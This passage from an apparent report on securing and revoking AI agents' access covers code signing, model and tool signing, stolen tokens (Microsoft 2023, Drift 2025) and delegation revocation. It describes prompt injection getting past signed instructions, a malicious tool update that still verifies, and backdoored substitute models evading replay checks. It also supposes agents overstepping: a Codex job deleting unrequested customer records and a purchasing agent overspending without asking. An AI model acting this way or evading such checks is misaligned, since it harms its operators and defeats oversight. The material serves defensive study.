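### The agent behind the app

Neither revocation cut anyone off from the Codex service. OpenAI said in its April post that the incident didn't affect the web versions of its software, customers' passwords or their API keys, which programs use to call its models. A programmer whose old copy went to the Trash could install the new version and keep using the same account and model.

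The program and the permission to use it are separate even on the user's own computer. OpenAI's instructions for automated jobs describe login credentials that Codex can keep in a file and reuse between runs, so deleting the program doesn't necessarily cancel them. Logging out clears the login saved on that machine but leaves the underlying credential valid, according to Simplified Guide's *How to log out of Codex*, so someone with a copy of it may still be able to use it.

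People can also use the hosted models without OpenAI's program. A software package documented on pkg.go.dev (2026) lets a different client sign in with a ChatGPT subscription and use the same service as Codex. Revoking OpenAI's Mac certificate does not affect this client, because OpenAI never signed it.

To cut off one user, OpenAI or the user's employer has to act on the account or its credentials. OpenAI's *Access tokens* describes a credential that lets businesses run Codex automatically, without a browser sign-in. An administrator can revoke any of these tokens in the company's workspace, and a revoked token can't start new runs. A token may last as little as one day or never expire.

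OpenAI can also withdraw a model from its servers. In the Apple Developer Forums thread *Codex integration just stopped working*, a user suggested that Codex had failed inside Xcode, Apple's programming tool, because OpenAI had removed the default model from ChatGPT subscriptions in June. Nobody had confirmed this, but if it is right, a change on OpenAI's servers stopped the agent while the signed program stayed on the Mac. The user thought other models still worked, so even this change may not have cut off customers' accounts.

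### A deleted folder

Suppose that on 20 April 2026 a company's scheduled Codex job, running an old but genuine version on a Mac, deleted a folder of customer records that nobody had asked it to touch. OpenAI's certificate was under suspicion at the time but had not yet been revoked.

The certificate identifies OpenAI as the program's publisher. The access token is more useful for attribution because it links the run to the employee who created the token. But anyone who copies the token can start runs as that employee, and OpenAI warns that sharing one token between teams makes audit trails harder to interpret.

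Identifying the program that acted may not establish who controlled it. Loupia (2026), in *Une faille de ChatGPT sur Mac exposait vos conversations et vos sessions*, reports that malware already on a Mac could take control of the ChatGPT app, read past conversations and use the user's browser sessions. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 25 September. An investigator couldn't have told from a valid signature on the app whether the user or the malware was in control.

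As in the hotel example, the signature verifies only part of the configuration, since it doesn't cover the job's instructions or the model on OpenAI's servers. It also doesn't establish Codex's authority, which depends on what the employee allowed it to do in that folder.

The best record in this case was the history of notarizations. OpenAI used it to check that nobody had obtained approval for a fake app under its name, a check any publisher needs to make after a suspected theft. But the history lists only releases, and the company needs a record of one run on one Mac, including the command that deleted the folder.

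Withdrawing the certificate would have been too late and too broad. The old version could still launch on 20 April, and by 8 May the company might have updated it and continued running the same faulty job. Its administrator could have revoked the job's token on the day of the deletion. However, Codex checks the token when a run starts, and OpenAI guarantees in its documentation only that a revoked token can't start another run. The administrator might therefore also have had to stop the running job by hand, and none of these measures would have restored the deleted folder.

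OpenAI revoked its certificate to protect its customers and its reputation, whereas Apple revoked Facebook's in 2019 as a punishment. OpenAI had to pay for an investigation and rebuild its apps, and customers who hadn't updated in time lost their copies. Apple reserves the right to revoke a certificate at its sole discretion, so it could in principle punish OpenAI for an agent's conduct too. But that would take Codex away from all Mac users because of one company's folder, and that company would still have to seek compensation under its contract with OpenAI.

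## Signing the agent itself: models, instructions and tools

OpenAI found no malware signed with its certificates in 2026, but in 2020 SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes network management software, unknowingly signed malware and sent it to its customers. The signature correctly identified SolarWinds as the publisher, but customers wrongly concluded from this that the software was safe.

### A valid signature on a bad update

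The attackers, whom the US government has identified as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, first practised by adding test code to Orion, a suite of SolarWinds products. From February 2020 they hid a backdoor in a file that went into Orion's updates. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) reports that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update. The attackers then spied on a smaller group, including federal agencies. According to Krebs on Security (2020), the security company FireEye found that several of these updates had been signed with SolarWinds's certificate between March and May 2020.

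CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* confirms that the malicious file was "signed by the legitimate SolarWinds code signing certificate". Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack* reports that the attackers probably added their code early in the build, before the signing step. They didn't need to steal the private key. The public log of signed files that Kim and colleagues proposed for Windows probably wouldn't have exposed them, because SolarWinds would have recognised the updates as its own releases.

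The certificate that signed the backdoored SolarWinds software was revoked late, after Microsoft and other companies had already cut the backdoor off from its controllers by redirecting its network traffic. N-able's *Digital Certificate Update for MSP Products* (2020), a notice to customers of a SolarWinds business, shows that the revocation date moved to 22 February 2021 and then to 8 March, 85 days after the US government's emergency directive about the breach. Because the certificate had also signed many products that weren't known to be affected, SolarWinds (2021) had to rebuild and re-release them. It warned that new installations of the old versions would fail, but that customers might see no immediate effect on copies they had already installed.

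### What a signature on a model covers

An agent's builder could make the same mistake as SolarWinds, but first someone has to decide which of the agent's parts to sign. The model is the obvious place to start, because nobody can spot a malicious change by reading its weights, the way a programmer might spot one in code. Google (2025) gives this as a reason for signing models.

The main format for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists the hash of every file in a release. The release can include the weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into units the model can process), configuration files and datasets. One signature covers the whole list, so changing any file makes verification fail. NVIDIA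 signs model versions in this format.

The "configuration files" here describe the model. They don't include the procurement firm's instructions to its purchasing agent, because the team that trains a model is usually not the team that deploys it, as OpenSSF points out.

The recipient has to run the check and decide whose signature to accept. Sigstore is a signing service that records signatures in a public transparency log. Its *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that the recipient names the expected signer when verifying a model. Like the log proposed for Windows, Sigstore's log can reveal signatures made with stolen credentials, but it can't reveal a compromised release like SolarWinds's.

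### Signed descriptions and tool lists

An agent that deals with other companies' agents may also publish a signed description of itself. In Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents, this description is an Agent Card. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required fields, including the agent's name, version, network addresses and skills; the signature is optional.

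Before signing a card, the publisher puts it into a standard form so that the same content always produces the same bytes. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the client then checks the signature with a public key from an address given alongside it. An impostor could give the address of their own key, so the client needs a list of signers it trusts. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that operators have to set their own trust policy, including what to do when a key or card is revoked. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building toolkit AG2, describes signing and verification as separate options, each of which a developer has to turn on.

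A signed card makes it harder to redirect a client to a different server. It doesn't identify the model's weights or the operator's instructions, and Google Cloud's list of the card's fields includes neither. This is deliberate, because the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together without sharing "their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". Companies have good reasons to keep these private, but an investigator would want to see all of them.

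Tool definitions come from another party. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Under MCP, a tool server sends the agent's software a list of definitions, each with a name, a description for the model to read and the inputs the tool accepts. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) warn in *ETDI* that the standard protocol gives the software no way to verify who wrote a definition. They propose that the tool's provider sign the whole definition, including its version and the permissions it needs. The agent's software would check the signature, compare the definition with the one the user approved, and ask for approval again if anything had changed.

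An example in the proposal exposes one of its weaknesses. A user approves a tool that downloads desktop wallpaper, and weeks later the provider changes the program on its server to also search the user's documents for financial information. The signed definition may include a hash of the tool's interface, meaning the requests it accepts and the answers it returns. If the interface stays the same, the definition still verifies even though the program has changed.

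*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, recommends checking a tool's signature both when the agent loads the tool and when it uses it, and keeping the signed definitions and a history of changes in a registry. These measures are still proposals. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) would add signed tool definitions as a layer around MCP, but its August revision was still an individual's draft.

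### Attesting to what is running

A signature on a file can't show that a server is running that file. Hardware attestation is meant to show this. A processor hashes the software loaded into its protected area and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. Someone elsewhere can then compare the hash with the one they expect.

This would help the hotel, whose agent uses a model on the model company's servers, because neither the hotel nor the procurement firm has the weights needed to check the model's signature. However, Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, reports that most hosted model services lack the necessary hardware. Another draft by Sharif proposes tying a signing key to a particular deployed model and signing each of its outputs. One problem it cites is that providers can replace a model with a weaker one without telling customers.

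Attestation has the same limit as the signature on Orion. It would have confirmed that a customer's server was running the genuine SolarWinds release, even though that release contained the backdoor. Otsuka and colleagues similarly note that systems that issue credentials to running processes authenticate "the container and not the content".

### One agent on three days

Suppose the procurement firm downloads a signed model and runs it on its own servers so it can check the weights. On Monday, the agent's instructions are to ask the hotel before placing any order above $2,000. On Tuesday, someone at the firm raises the limit to $12,000. On Wednesday, the firm adds a signed tool that pays deposits to suppliers.

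| Check | Monday | Tuesday: changed instruction | Wednesday: new tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the vendor's program | Verifies | Verifies | Verifies |
| Signature on the model | Verifies | Verifies | Verifies |
| Signature on the Agent Card | Verifies | Verifies | Verifies |
| Signatures on the tool definitions | Verify | Verify | Verify, including the new one |
| Hash of Monday's instructions | Matches | Doesn't match | Doesn't match |

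The Agent Card still verifies on Wednesday because it lists the services the agent offers to others, and the firm hasn't changed those.

The agent asked about a $3,000 order on Monday, but on Tuesday it bought $9,000 of tables without asking. An investigator with only the signatures would find no difference between the two days and might reasonably blame the model's unpredictability. The hash in the last row would show that the instructions had changed, but the investigator would need both versions of the text and a record of the edit to learn how they had changed and who changed them.

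On Wednesday the agent pays a $1,500 deposit to the wrong supplier. Every signature verifies, and the new tool may have worked as its provider intended. The investigator has to find out that the agent couldn't make payments until that morning, and that the firm decided to let it. Bhatt and colleagues propose software that would store the firm's approval of the tool. That record would help the investigator if the firm kept it.

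The firm could also sign and timestamp every version of its instructions and send the hotel a copy. This is technically simple, since instructions are just text. Getting a firm to volunteer evidence against itself would be harder, so the hotel would probably have to require this in its contract.

### Text that nobody signed

Even if the firm had signed every component and left them all unchanged, the agent could behave differently from one day to the next. The model's outputs vary, and the agent may also have a memory. If it has stored a complaint about one supplier's late deliveries, it may avoid that supplier next month even though the signatures are the same.

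Text that the agent reads during a task causes a more serious problem. The software around the model can keep the firm's instructions, the tool definitions and a supplier's web page separate, but the model receives them all as one sequence of text. Zhou notes that tool definitions and a user's words are the same kind of input once they are inside the model. Signing the firm's instructions can't prevent other text from acting as an instruction, so prompt injection works even against an agent whose components are all genuine.

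Developers train models to give priority to the operator's instructions, and they add filters and other safeguards. These measures are necessary. Zhou cites a study by Ghosh and colleagues in which all 2,596 security attacks on an NVIDIA research assistant succeeded when it had no safeguards. An agent with safeguards should do better, but signing it adds none of that protection.

Suppliers could sign their web pages too. If a page misdirected the agent, the hotel would know which company had published it. But a supplier's page may include customer reviews, and the supplier's signature would also cover a malicious review.

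### A certificate that lists the agent's tools

Zhou's March 2026 paper describes a certificate that would have stopped the agent on Wednesday. It extends the standard certificate format to include the model's name and version, a hash of the agent's complete tool list, and limits on what the agent may delegate to other agents. Whenever the agent requests access, the verifying software hashes its current tool list and compares that hash with the one in the certificate. If they differ, the software refuses access until the agent has a new certificate.

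The certificate wouldn't have detected Tuesday's edit. Zhou separates an agent's capabilities, which determine what it can do, from its context, which affects what it chooses to do. Instructions and memory belong to the context, so changing them doesn't change the hash of the tool list. For context, the paper uses a separate ledger, in which sender and recipient both sign a hash of each message. After an incident, the parties produce the original messages, and the investigator checks them against the hashes. This would reveal Tuesday's edit only if the firm had recorded its instructions in the ledger.

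Zhou tested the system on a group of five agents that used Claude models. The checks added about 10 milliseconds to runs of about a minute and raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs. The system detected all seven staged attacks, including an added tool, a substituted model and an altered log. OAuth, a widely used authorisation standard, and OpenTelemetry, a standard for recording software activity, detected none of them. This comparison favours the new system because the attacks targeted properties it was designed to check. In separate tests based on recorded prompt injections, the system could trace where the malicious text had entered but didn't prevent the attacks.

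The certificate has some of the same gaps as signed tool definitions. If a tool's code is private, the certificate covers only its public description, so the provider can change the code without changing the hash. If a tool lets the agent run code, the certificate shows that the agent has this ability but can't limit what the code does. Each update also requires a new certificate, so ten tools updated weekly would need about 520 a year. Zhou suggests approving a range of versions at once, but a tool's behavior could then change within that range without anyone approving the change.

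Zhou also assumes that the people, companies and certificate authorities above the agents aren't compromised. That assumption would not have held at SolarWinds, which attackers had compromised.

### Running the model again

A certificate can name one model while the agent uses another. When attestation isn't available, Zhou proposes rerunning the declared model on the recorded input and comparing the new output with the original. This works only if the model gives similar answers each time.

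Zhou measured how similar outputs were for nine models from seven providers, using the setting that should make outputs least random. The paper describes sending each model 100 prompts ten times, which would be 9,000 calls, but reports 5,400. The main score is the share of character positions at which two outputs match. Repeated outputs from Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.987, while those from Kimi K2.5 averaged 0.169. Outputs from different models averaged 0.114. These models are now old, so their ranking matters less than how widely the scores vary.

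The score doesn't reliably show whether an agent did the right thing. "Order 20 chairs" and "Order 90 chairs" match in 14 of 15 character positions, for a score of 0.93. "Order 20 chairs" and "Please order 20 chairs" mean the same but match in no positions, because the extra word shifts everything after it. Zhou's threshold for prose is 0.10, so the check would accept the wrong quantity and reject the polite version. Zhou's three other similarity measures also compare text rather than the consequences of an order.

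Even for identifying models, one comparison is weak evidence. At the best threshold Zhou found for the character score, the check would reject some genuine outputs and accept some substitutes, and these two error rates add up to 43%. Repeating the check helps with models that reproduce their answers reliably, but with other models an honest agent may fail too.

Zhou calculates how much a substitute that passes many checks could still differ from the original. If it would fail on a share *p* of prompts, its chance of passing *n* randomly chosen checks is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this chance at 1% gives *p* = 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*). With 200 checks, *p* is about 2.3%, so an investigator could be 99% confident that the substitute would fail on no more than 2.3% of similar prompts. If the agent placed 10,000 orders, about 230 could still be suspect. The calculation also requires the test prompts to resemble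 the agent's real work. A substitute that misbehaved only with one rarely used supplier could easily pass.

Zhou tested the check on some deliberate substitutes, which were small downloadable models retrained to contain hidden behaviour. It detected at least 90% of them in every configuration. The retraining had also changed the models' ordinary answers, which made the substitutes easy to detect. Zhou acknowledges that subtler changes might escape detection.

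Replaying every task also at least doubles the computing required. If several agents work in sequence and one can't be replayed, checking the later ones shows only that they correctly processed whatever they received. Replay might help a company audit a sample of routine work, but it would be a weak basis for deciding who owes the hotel $4,000.

### Models that anyone can download

The owner of a hosted model can withdraw it from every customer at once, but cannot do the same with a downloadable model, because the copies are on other people's computers. A signature can show that a copy is authentic, which protects someone who wants the genuine model from installing an altered one.

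However, the holder has to choose to check the signature. IBM offers signatures on its Granite models for "security-conscious users", who install a separate program, give it the signature file and specify IBM's identity as the expected signer. The model runs just as well if they skip these steps. On a Mac, by contrast, Apple's software checks apps automatically.

Revocation therefore reaches very few people. Suppose 50,000 people download a model, 20% of them verify its signature, and the publisher later revokes the signature after finding a dangerous flaw. If one in ten of those who verified it check again, 1,000 people, or 2% of those who downloaded the model, will learn of the revocation this way, and they can still run the model.

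Holders can also retrain the model, which changes the weights, so the publisher's signature no longer verifies. A failed check shows that the files differ from the release, but not who changed them or whether the change was harmful. Otsuka and colleagues add that people can run copies of the weights in many places at once, and that nobody can enforce a limit of one running copy without tying the model to particular hardware.

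A company can still set up its own servers to refuse unsigned or withdrawn models. Outsiders can't force it to, but they can refuse to deal with its agents. The purchasing agent needs credentials to place an order, whatever model it runs, and a supplier can reject them.

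## Stolen tokens: Microsoft's signing key in 2023 and the Drift chatbot in 2025

A supplier can reject an agent whose credential is invalid, but a stolen credential passes the same checks as one used by its owner. Agents mostly act with access tokens, so a stolen token, or a stolen key for signing tokens, affects them more directly than a stolen software-signing key. In 2023, spies used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge tokens and read the email of senior US officials. In 2025, a thief copied the Drift chatbot's tokens and used them to take data from companies that had installed it.

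### How a provider signs tokens

Most online services rely on an identity provider, such as Microsoft's or Google's login system, to check users. After a user or an agent logs in, the provider issues a token and signs it with a private key. The token contains the account's name, the service it may use, its permissions and an expiry time. An email service that receives the token checks the signature with the provider's public key, checks the expiry time and opens the mailbox. The service never receives a password, and often it doesn't contact the provider.

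Suppose the hotel's purchasing agent gets a one-hour token from a provider that serves 2,000 firms with five agents each. A thief who copies the token can place orders as that one agent until the token expires. If the thief copies the provider's signing key instead, he can impersonate any of the 10,000 agents, even if the firms have protected their own tokens perfectly, because every service that trusts the provider will accept any token signed with that key.

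Cancelling one agent's token doesn't stop a thief who can make another, so the provider has to withdraw the signing key. This is less disruptive than a hard revocation of a code-signing certificate, because tokens don't have to last for years and honest users whose tokens stop working can log in again. Noticing the theft is the difficult part. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Ryan Galluzzo of NIST says a stolen signing key makes it "much, much more challenging to both detect attacks and deal with those attacks", because the thief's tokens look legitimate.

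### A key from 2016

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government officials and private-sector experts, published the fullest account of the Microsoft theft, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Microsoft created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced consumer keys infrequently and by hand, and Microsoft stopped replacing them in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to that manual process. It had automated replacement for business accounts but not for consumer ones, and no system alerted the responsible teams to old keys. In 2023, Microsoft's services still accepted tokens signed with the 2016 key.

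A consumer key should have worked only for consumer mailboxes, but a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens made it work for business accounts too. Whoever held the key could get into essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

Storm-0558, a hacking group that the Board associates with the Chinese government, held the key. The group used it selectively, reading mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

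The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department had paid for a premium licence that included a log of access to its mailboxes, and its security team had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual entries in that log. The alert had produced false alarms before, and the activity in June 2023 could have been normal, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. Few if any other victims had the same log, and Microsoft couldn't supply it retrospectively to customers without the licence. The Commerce Department, another victim, therefore couldn't fully examine what had happened in its mailboxes.

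The Board dates the first known access to 15 May and Microsoft's invalidation of the key to 24 June, 40 days later. The State Department's report came 32 days after the first known access and eight days before the invalidation. These figures are approximate. Access may have begun earlier, since standard logs covered only 30 days, and the Board elsewhere says that Microsoft identified the key on about 26 June, two days after the date it gives for the invalidation.

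Withdrawing the key seems to have worked. The group almost immediately turned to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. The withdrawal also helped the investigators, because Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with the key, so any token signed with it had to come from the intruders. If the key had still been in daily use, the investigators would have had to separate forged tokens from millions of genuine ones.

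Microsoft could not establish how or when the group got the key, and had no logs that could settle the question. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider's involvement and the use of a quantum computer capable of breaking the cryptography. In September 2023 it announced that the key had most probably leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but didn't correct the announcement until March 2024. It also couldn't rule out that the group had taken other keys. The Board considered a theft by unknown means far more serious than an explained one, because the company can't tell whether it has fixed the weakness that allowed it.

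The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The Board acted as a forum in Bovens's sense, and Microsoft corrected its announcement only after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. But the Board's review ended with recommendations, which gave no remedy to the people whose mail Storm-0558 had read.

### Drift's tokens

Drift, made by the sales software company Salesloft, is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* described Drift as an AI agent. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, the service where they kept their customer records, and Drift held a token for each connection.

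According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to the company's account on GitHub, a code-hosting service, from March to June 2025. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. The tokens were genuine and customers had authorised them, so the intruder did not need a signing key. The theft did not involve the chatbot's model.

According to Google's report on the case, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the thief exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access tokens and its refresh tokens, which an app uses to get new access tokens without asking the customer to log in again. This prevented further theft through those connections, but the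 thief had probably finished with most of them by then.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. A later article in The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed by September that the breach had affected them. Some of the organisations in Google's count may have lost nothing, and the 22 don't include any affected companies that stayed silent.

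Salesloft at first wrongly told customers that the problem affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens too, 19 days after the thief used them. Elastic, a software company that had received no warning, searched its systems anyway and found one email account exposed in this way.

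Salesloft could not revoke some of the credentials. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to cancel those keys themselves in each service. The thief had also searched the stolen Salesforce data for passwords and cloud access keys that people had left in their records. If an employee of the hotel had pasted a cloud key into a support request, the key would have kept working after 20 August until the hotel found and replaced it. Bulk revocation covers only the credentials the issuer knows about, so it may miss others that a thief has already taken.

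The breach also hurt Salesloft. Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace and later disabled all of Salesloft's other connections, although nobody had found any misuse of them. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September. Customers did much of the remaining cleanup. Workday learned of the problem on 23 August. It disconnected the app, invalidated Drift's tokens itself, hired a forensic firm and began checking which of its suppliers used Drift.

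### Binding a token to its holder

Drift's tokens were bearer tokens, so they worked for anyone who had a copy. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post about agents, warns that developers are repeating an old mistake by giving agents long-lived tokens and API keys, often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. It recommends short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, and proof of possession, which requires whoever presents a token to show that they hold a matching private key.

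One standard for this is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). The agent's software creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. When the identity provider issues a token, it includes a hash of the agent's public key. For each request, the agent signs a short message containing the address it is calling and the time. The service checks that the provider signed the token, that the agent's key signed the message, and that this key matches the hash in the token. A thief who has only the token can't sign the message. Copying an old message doesn't help much, because it covers one address and soon expires.

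Proof of possession would have limited the Drift theft if Salesforce had required it and Salesloft had stored the private keys apart from the tokens. The second condition is harder to meet, because the intruder was inside Drift's cloud environment and would have taken any private key stored in the same database as the tokens. If Salesloft had kept the key in hardware that prevents copying, the intruder would have had to steal the data through Drift's own servers, where Salesloft had a better chance of noticing.

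Proof of possession would have done little against the forged Microsoft tokens. The check relies on the provider's signature to tie each token to an agent's key, and Storm-0558 could produce that signature. The Cyber Safety Review Board still recommended binding tokens, partly because investigators had spent a lot of time on the mistaken theory that someone had copied tokens from the victims. If copied tokens had been useless, the investigators could have dismissed that theory sooner.

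| Measure | Microsoft's signing key | Drift's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Binding each token to its holder's key | Little effect | Stops a thief who has only the token |
| Checking each token against a list of those issued | Exposes forged tokens | No effect, because the tokens were genuine |
| Replacing signing keys every month | Retires the 2016 key long before 2023 | No effect |
| Accepting tokens only from known network addresses | Impractical for people who read email while travelling | Blocks anyone outside Drift's own network |

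Google uses the measure in the second row for as many of its tokens as it can. It records these tokens when it issues them, so it can recognise a token it never issued. The Board notes that this isn't possible when an outside company's service relies on a cloud provider's tokens. This seriously limits the measure's use for agents, which often present one company's token to another company's service.

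Replacing keys monthly, as in the third row, helps only if services also stop accepting the old keys. Microsoft suspects, without direct evidence, that Storm-0558 got the key during an earlier break-in between April and August 2021. If so, a key that expired within a month would have stopped working more than a year before the group read anyone's mail.

NIST also completed more detailed guidance on tokens in September 2026 (NIST, 2026). The draft, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), responds to recent attacks on major cloud providers. It recommends limiting how widely services trust any one signing key and listing in each token the service it is meant for. It also bases a token's permitted lifetime partly on whether the system can revoke tokens and detect a compromise. In the example of the 2,000 firms, giving each firm its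 own signing key would reduce the number of agents exposed by one stolen key from 10,000 to five. The guidance is for federal agencies and their cloud providers, and it is voluntary unless a policy or contract requires it.

### Blaming the account's owner

In both cases, the logs recorded the intruder's activity under a legitimate account, so an investigator who took the entries at face value would have blamed the wrong party. Storm-0558's tokens identified it to Microsoft's email service as the officials whose mail it was reading. In the Salesforce logs, the thief's activity appeared under the "Drift connection user", the account that the chatbot used every day.

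Investigators initially suspected the wrong cause. Microsoft first assumed that the State Department had lost a password or a device. On Microsoft's advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre suspected that the intruders were stealing tokens from victims' devices, particularly iPhones and iPads, and spent two days collecting as many as it could, but the devices were not involved. Congressman Don Bacon, another victim, changed his password after a warning from Microsoft that he thought might be fraudulent. A new password does not stop someone who can sign tokens, and the FBI later told him that he had done nothing wrong.

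Investigators found the real culprits through evidence outside the credential. The State Department's alert compared the applications opening its mailboxes with those that normally did. Salesloft told its partners to suspect any valid Drift token used from outside a known list of network addresses, because all genuine Drift traffic came from that list. The thief deleted some traces of the exports, but the logs survived.

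An invented example shows how much this extra evidence can matter. Suppose companies dispute 10,000 orders placed with agents' tokens, and thieves placed 200 of them. All the tokens were valid, so checking them leaves the probability of theft at 2%. Suppose also that 95% of the thieves' orders came from unfamiliar addresses, compared with 0.1% of the genuine agents' orders. Then about 200 disputed orders came from unfamiliar addresses, and thieves placed 190 of them, so an order from an unfamiliar address has a 95% probability of theft. But the other ten thieves' orders came from familiar addresses, which would strengthen the case against the wrong party.

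Unusual behaviour may be harder to spot in agents than in these two cases. The State Department had three years of experience with its mailboxes when it designed its alerts, and Drift's servers had fixed addresses. NIST notes that an agent can try several unpredictable routes to the same goal, including tools and data that nobody expected it to use. If the hotel's agent orders from a new supplier at midnight, a thief may be using its token, or the agent may have found chairs at a lower price.

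The uncertainty also helps a dishonest operator. If the procurement firm's agent overspends by $4,000, the firm can claim that somebody copied its bearer token, and the hotel may be unable to disprove it. Proof of possession would make that excuse much weaker, especially if the private key were in hardware that prevents copying. The firm would have to explain how a stranger came to use its machine, though it could still blame an intruder or a prompt injection.

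## Withdrawing an agent's access: a 2026 experiment with tool gateways

After the Drift theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every token the chatbot held for customers' Salesforce accounts. Companies will more often want to stop one agent or withdraw one permission while everything else keeps working. This is difficult if the agent has passed part of its access to other agents, or if the servers it uses have stored an earlier decision to let it in. A study from October 2026 measured what happens when a revocation reaches only some of those servers.

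### How access spreads

Suppose the hotel's purchasing agent has a second agent book deliveries. If it gave the delivery agent a copy of its own token, that agent could buy furniture too. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes a standard alternative in which the purchasing agent presents its token to the issuer and asks for a new one with narrower permissions. The new token can identify both the hotel and the delivery agent, and it can list a longer chain of delegations.

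If the delivery agent has to use another company's systems, it also needs a token from that company's issuer. Under the IETF's draft standard *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (2026), the agent first gets a signed grant from its own side's issuer, then presents it to the other company's issuer, which creates the token. Some newer token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let an agent make a token with narrower permissions without contacting any issuer. South notes that this suits loosely connected networks of agents, but it makes revocation harder, because the issuer may not know which tokens exist.

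Each agent uses its token at tool gateways. A gateway may cache its decision to avoid asking the issuer about every call, so an agent it approved at 9:00 can keep working until 10:00 without another check.

The number of things to cancel grows quickly. If the purchasing agent has delegated to three other agents, and all four use four gateways each, withdrawing the hotel's grant means cancelling four tokens and clearing 16 cached decisions. Jones and colleagues explain that token exchange doesn't create "a tight linkage" between the old token and the new one, and they leave it to each deployment to pass on revocations. South calls revocation down a chain of delegations "largely unsolved".

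### Which agents should lose access

*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) shows that the obvious way to withdraw a delegation, a cascade that cancels it and everything below it, can cancel too much or too little.

Cascading revocation cancels too much when agents share a helper. Suppose the purchasing agent and the hotel's accounts agent have both authorised the same payments agent, which has delegated currency conversion to a fourth agent. If only the purchasing agent's delegation is withdrawn, the payments agent still has valid authority from the accounts agent, but a cascade would shut down both the payments agent and the currency agent. Cascading revocation also misses agents when a chain of delegation crosses into another company. If the delivery agent has delegated to a warehouse agent run by a haulier, a cascade that covers only the procurement firm's systems will not reach the warehouse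 agent.

*VERA* proposes that an agent should keep its access if at least one unbroken chain still connects it to an original source of authority. If *G* is the whole network of delegations and *e* is the withdrawn one, the agents that should lose access are

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}),

meaning those that a chain reached before the withdrawal but that no chain reaches after it. Software has to apply this rule to simultaneous withdrawals together. If the purchasing and accounts agents both withdraw from the payments agent and the software handles the two requests separately, it will find each time that the other delegation is still valid, and the payments agent will keep running with no authority at all.

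Liu, Yu and Jiang tested the rule on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a popular toolkit for building agents. In 13 of them, at least one agent had authority from more than one source, and in eight, the sharing crossed organisations. In all 320 cases where a cascade would have cut off an agent that still had valid authority, the rule preserved the agent's access. These were test workflows, so they don't show how often companies' agents share helpers. The rule also assumes that one valid source of authority is enough, so it would be wrong for a payment that needs two approvals, where losing either should stop the agent.

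Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, add that an agent that keeps running after one grant is withdrawn should explicitly switch to its other grant. Otherwise the payments agent, still running because the accounts agent uses it, could keep paying for furniture under the purchasing agent's authority.

Another approach makes access lapse automatically. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) briefly describes a system called Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, in which each parent agent has to prove at regular intervals that it is still running. If the proofs stop, the agents below it lose their access within a limited time. Cutting off the descendants this way doesn't require a complete list of them, but if a parent crashes, its healthy descendants could lose access too.

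None of these methods gives the procurement firm power over the haulier's gateways. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes between agents that one organisation governs, agents that several organisations run under shared rules, and agents that meet on the open internet. One organisation can act on the whole system alone only in the first case; otherwise it has to ask others to act.

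### Standards for sending revocations

OpenID Foundation (2025) announced final versions of two standards that companies can use for security notices. The Shared Signals Framework covers how systems send each other the notices, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines what some of them contain. According to a presentation at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, the sender signs each notice, then either pushes it to the receiver or holds it until the receiver asks for new ones (polling).

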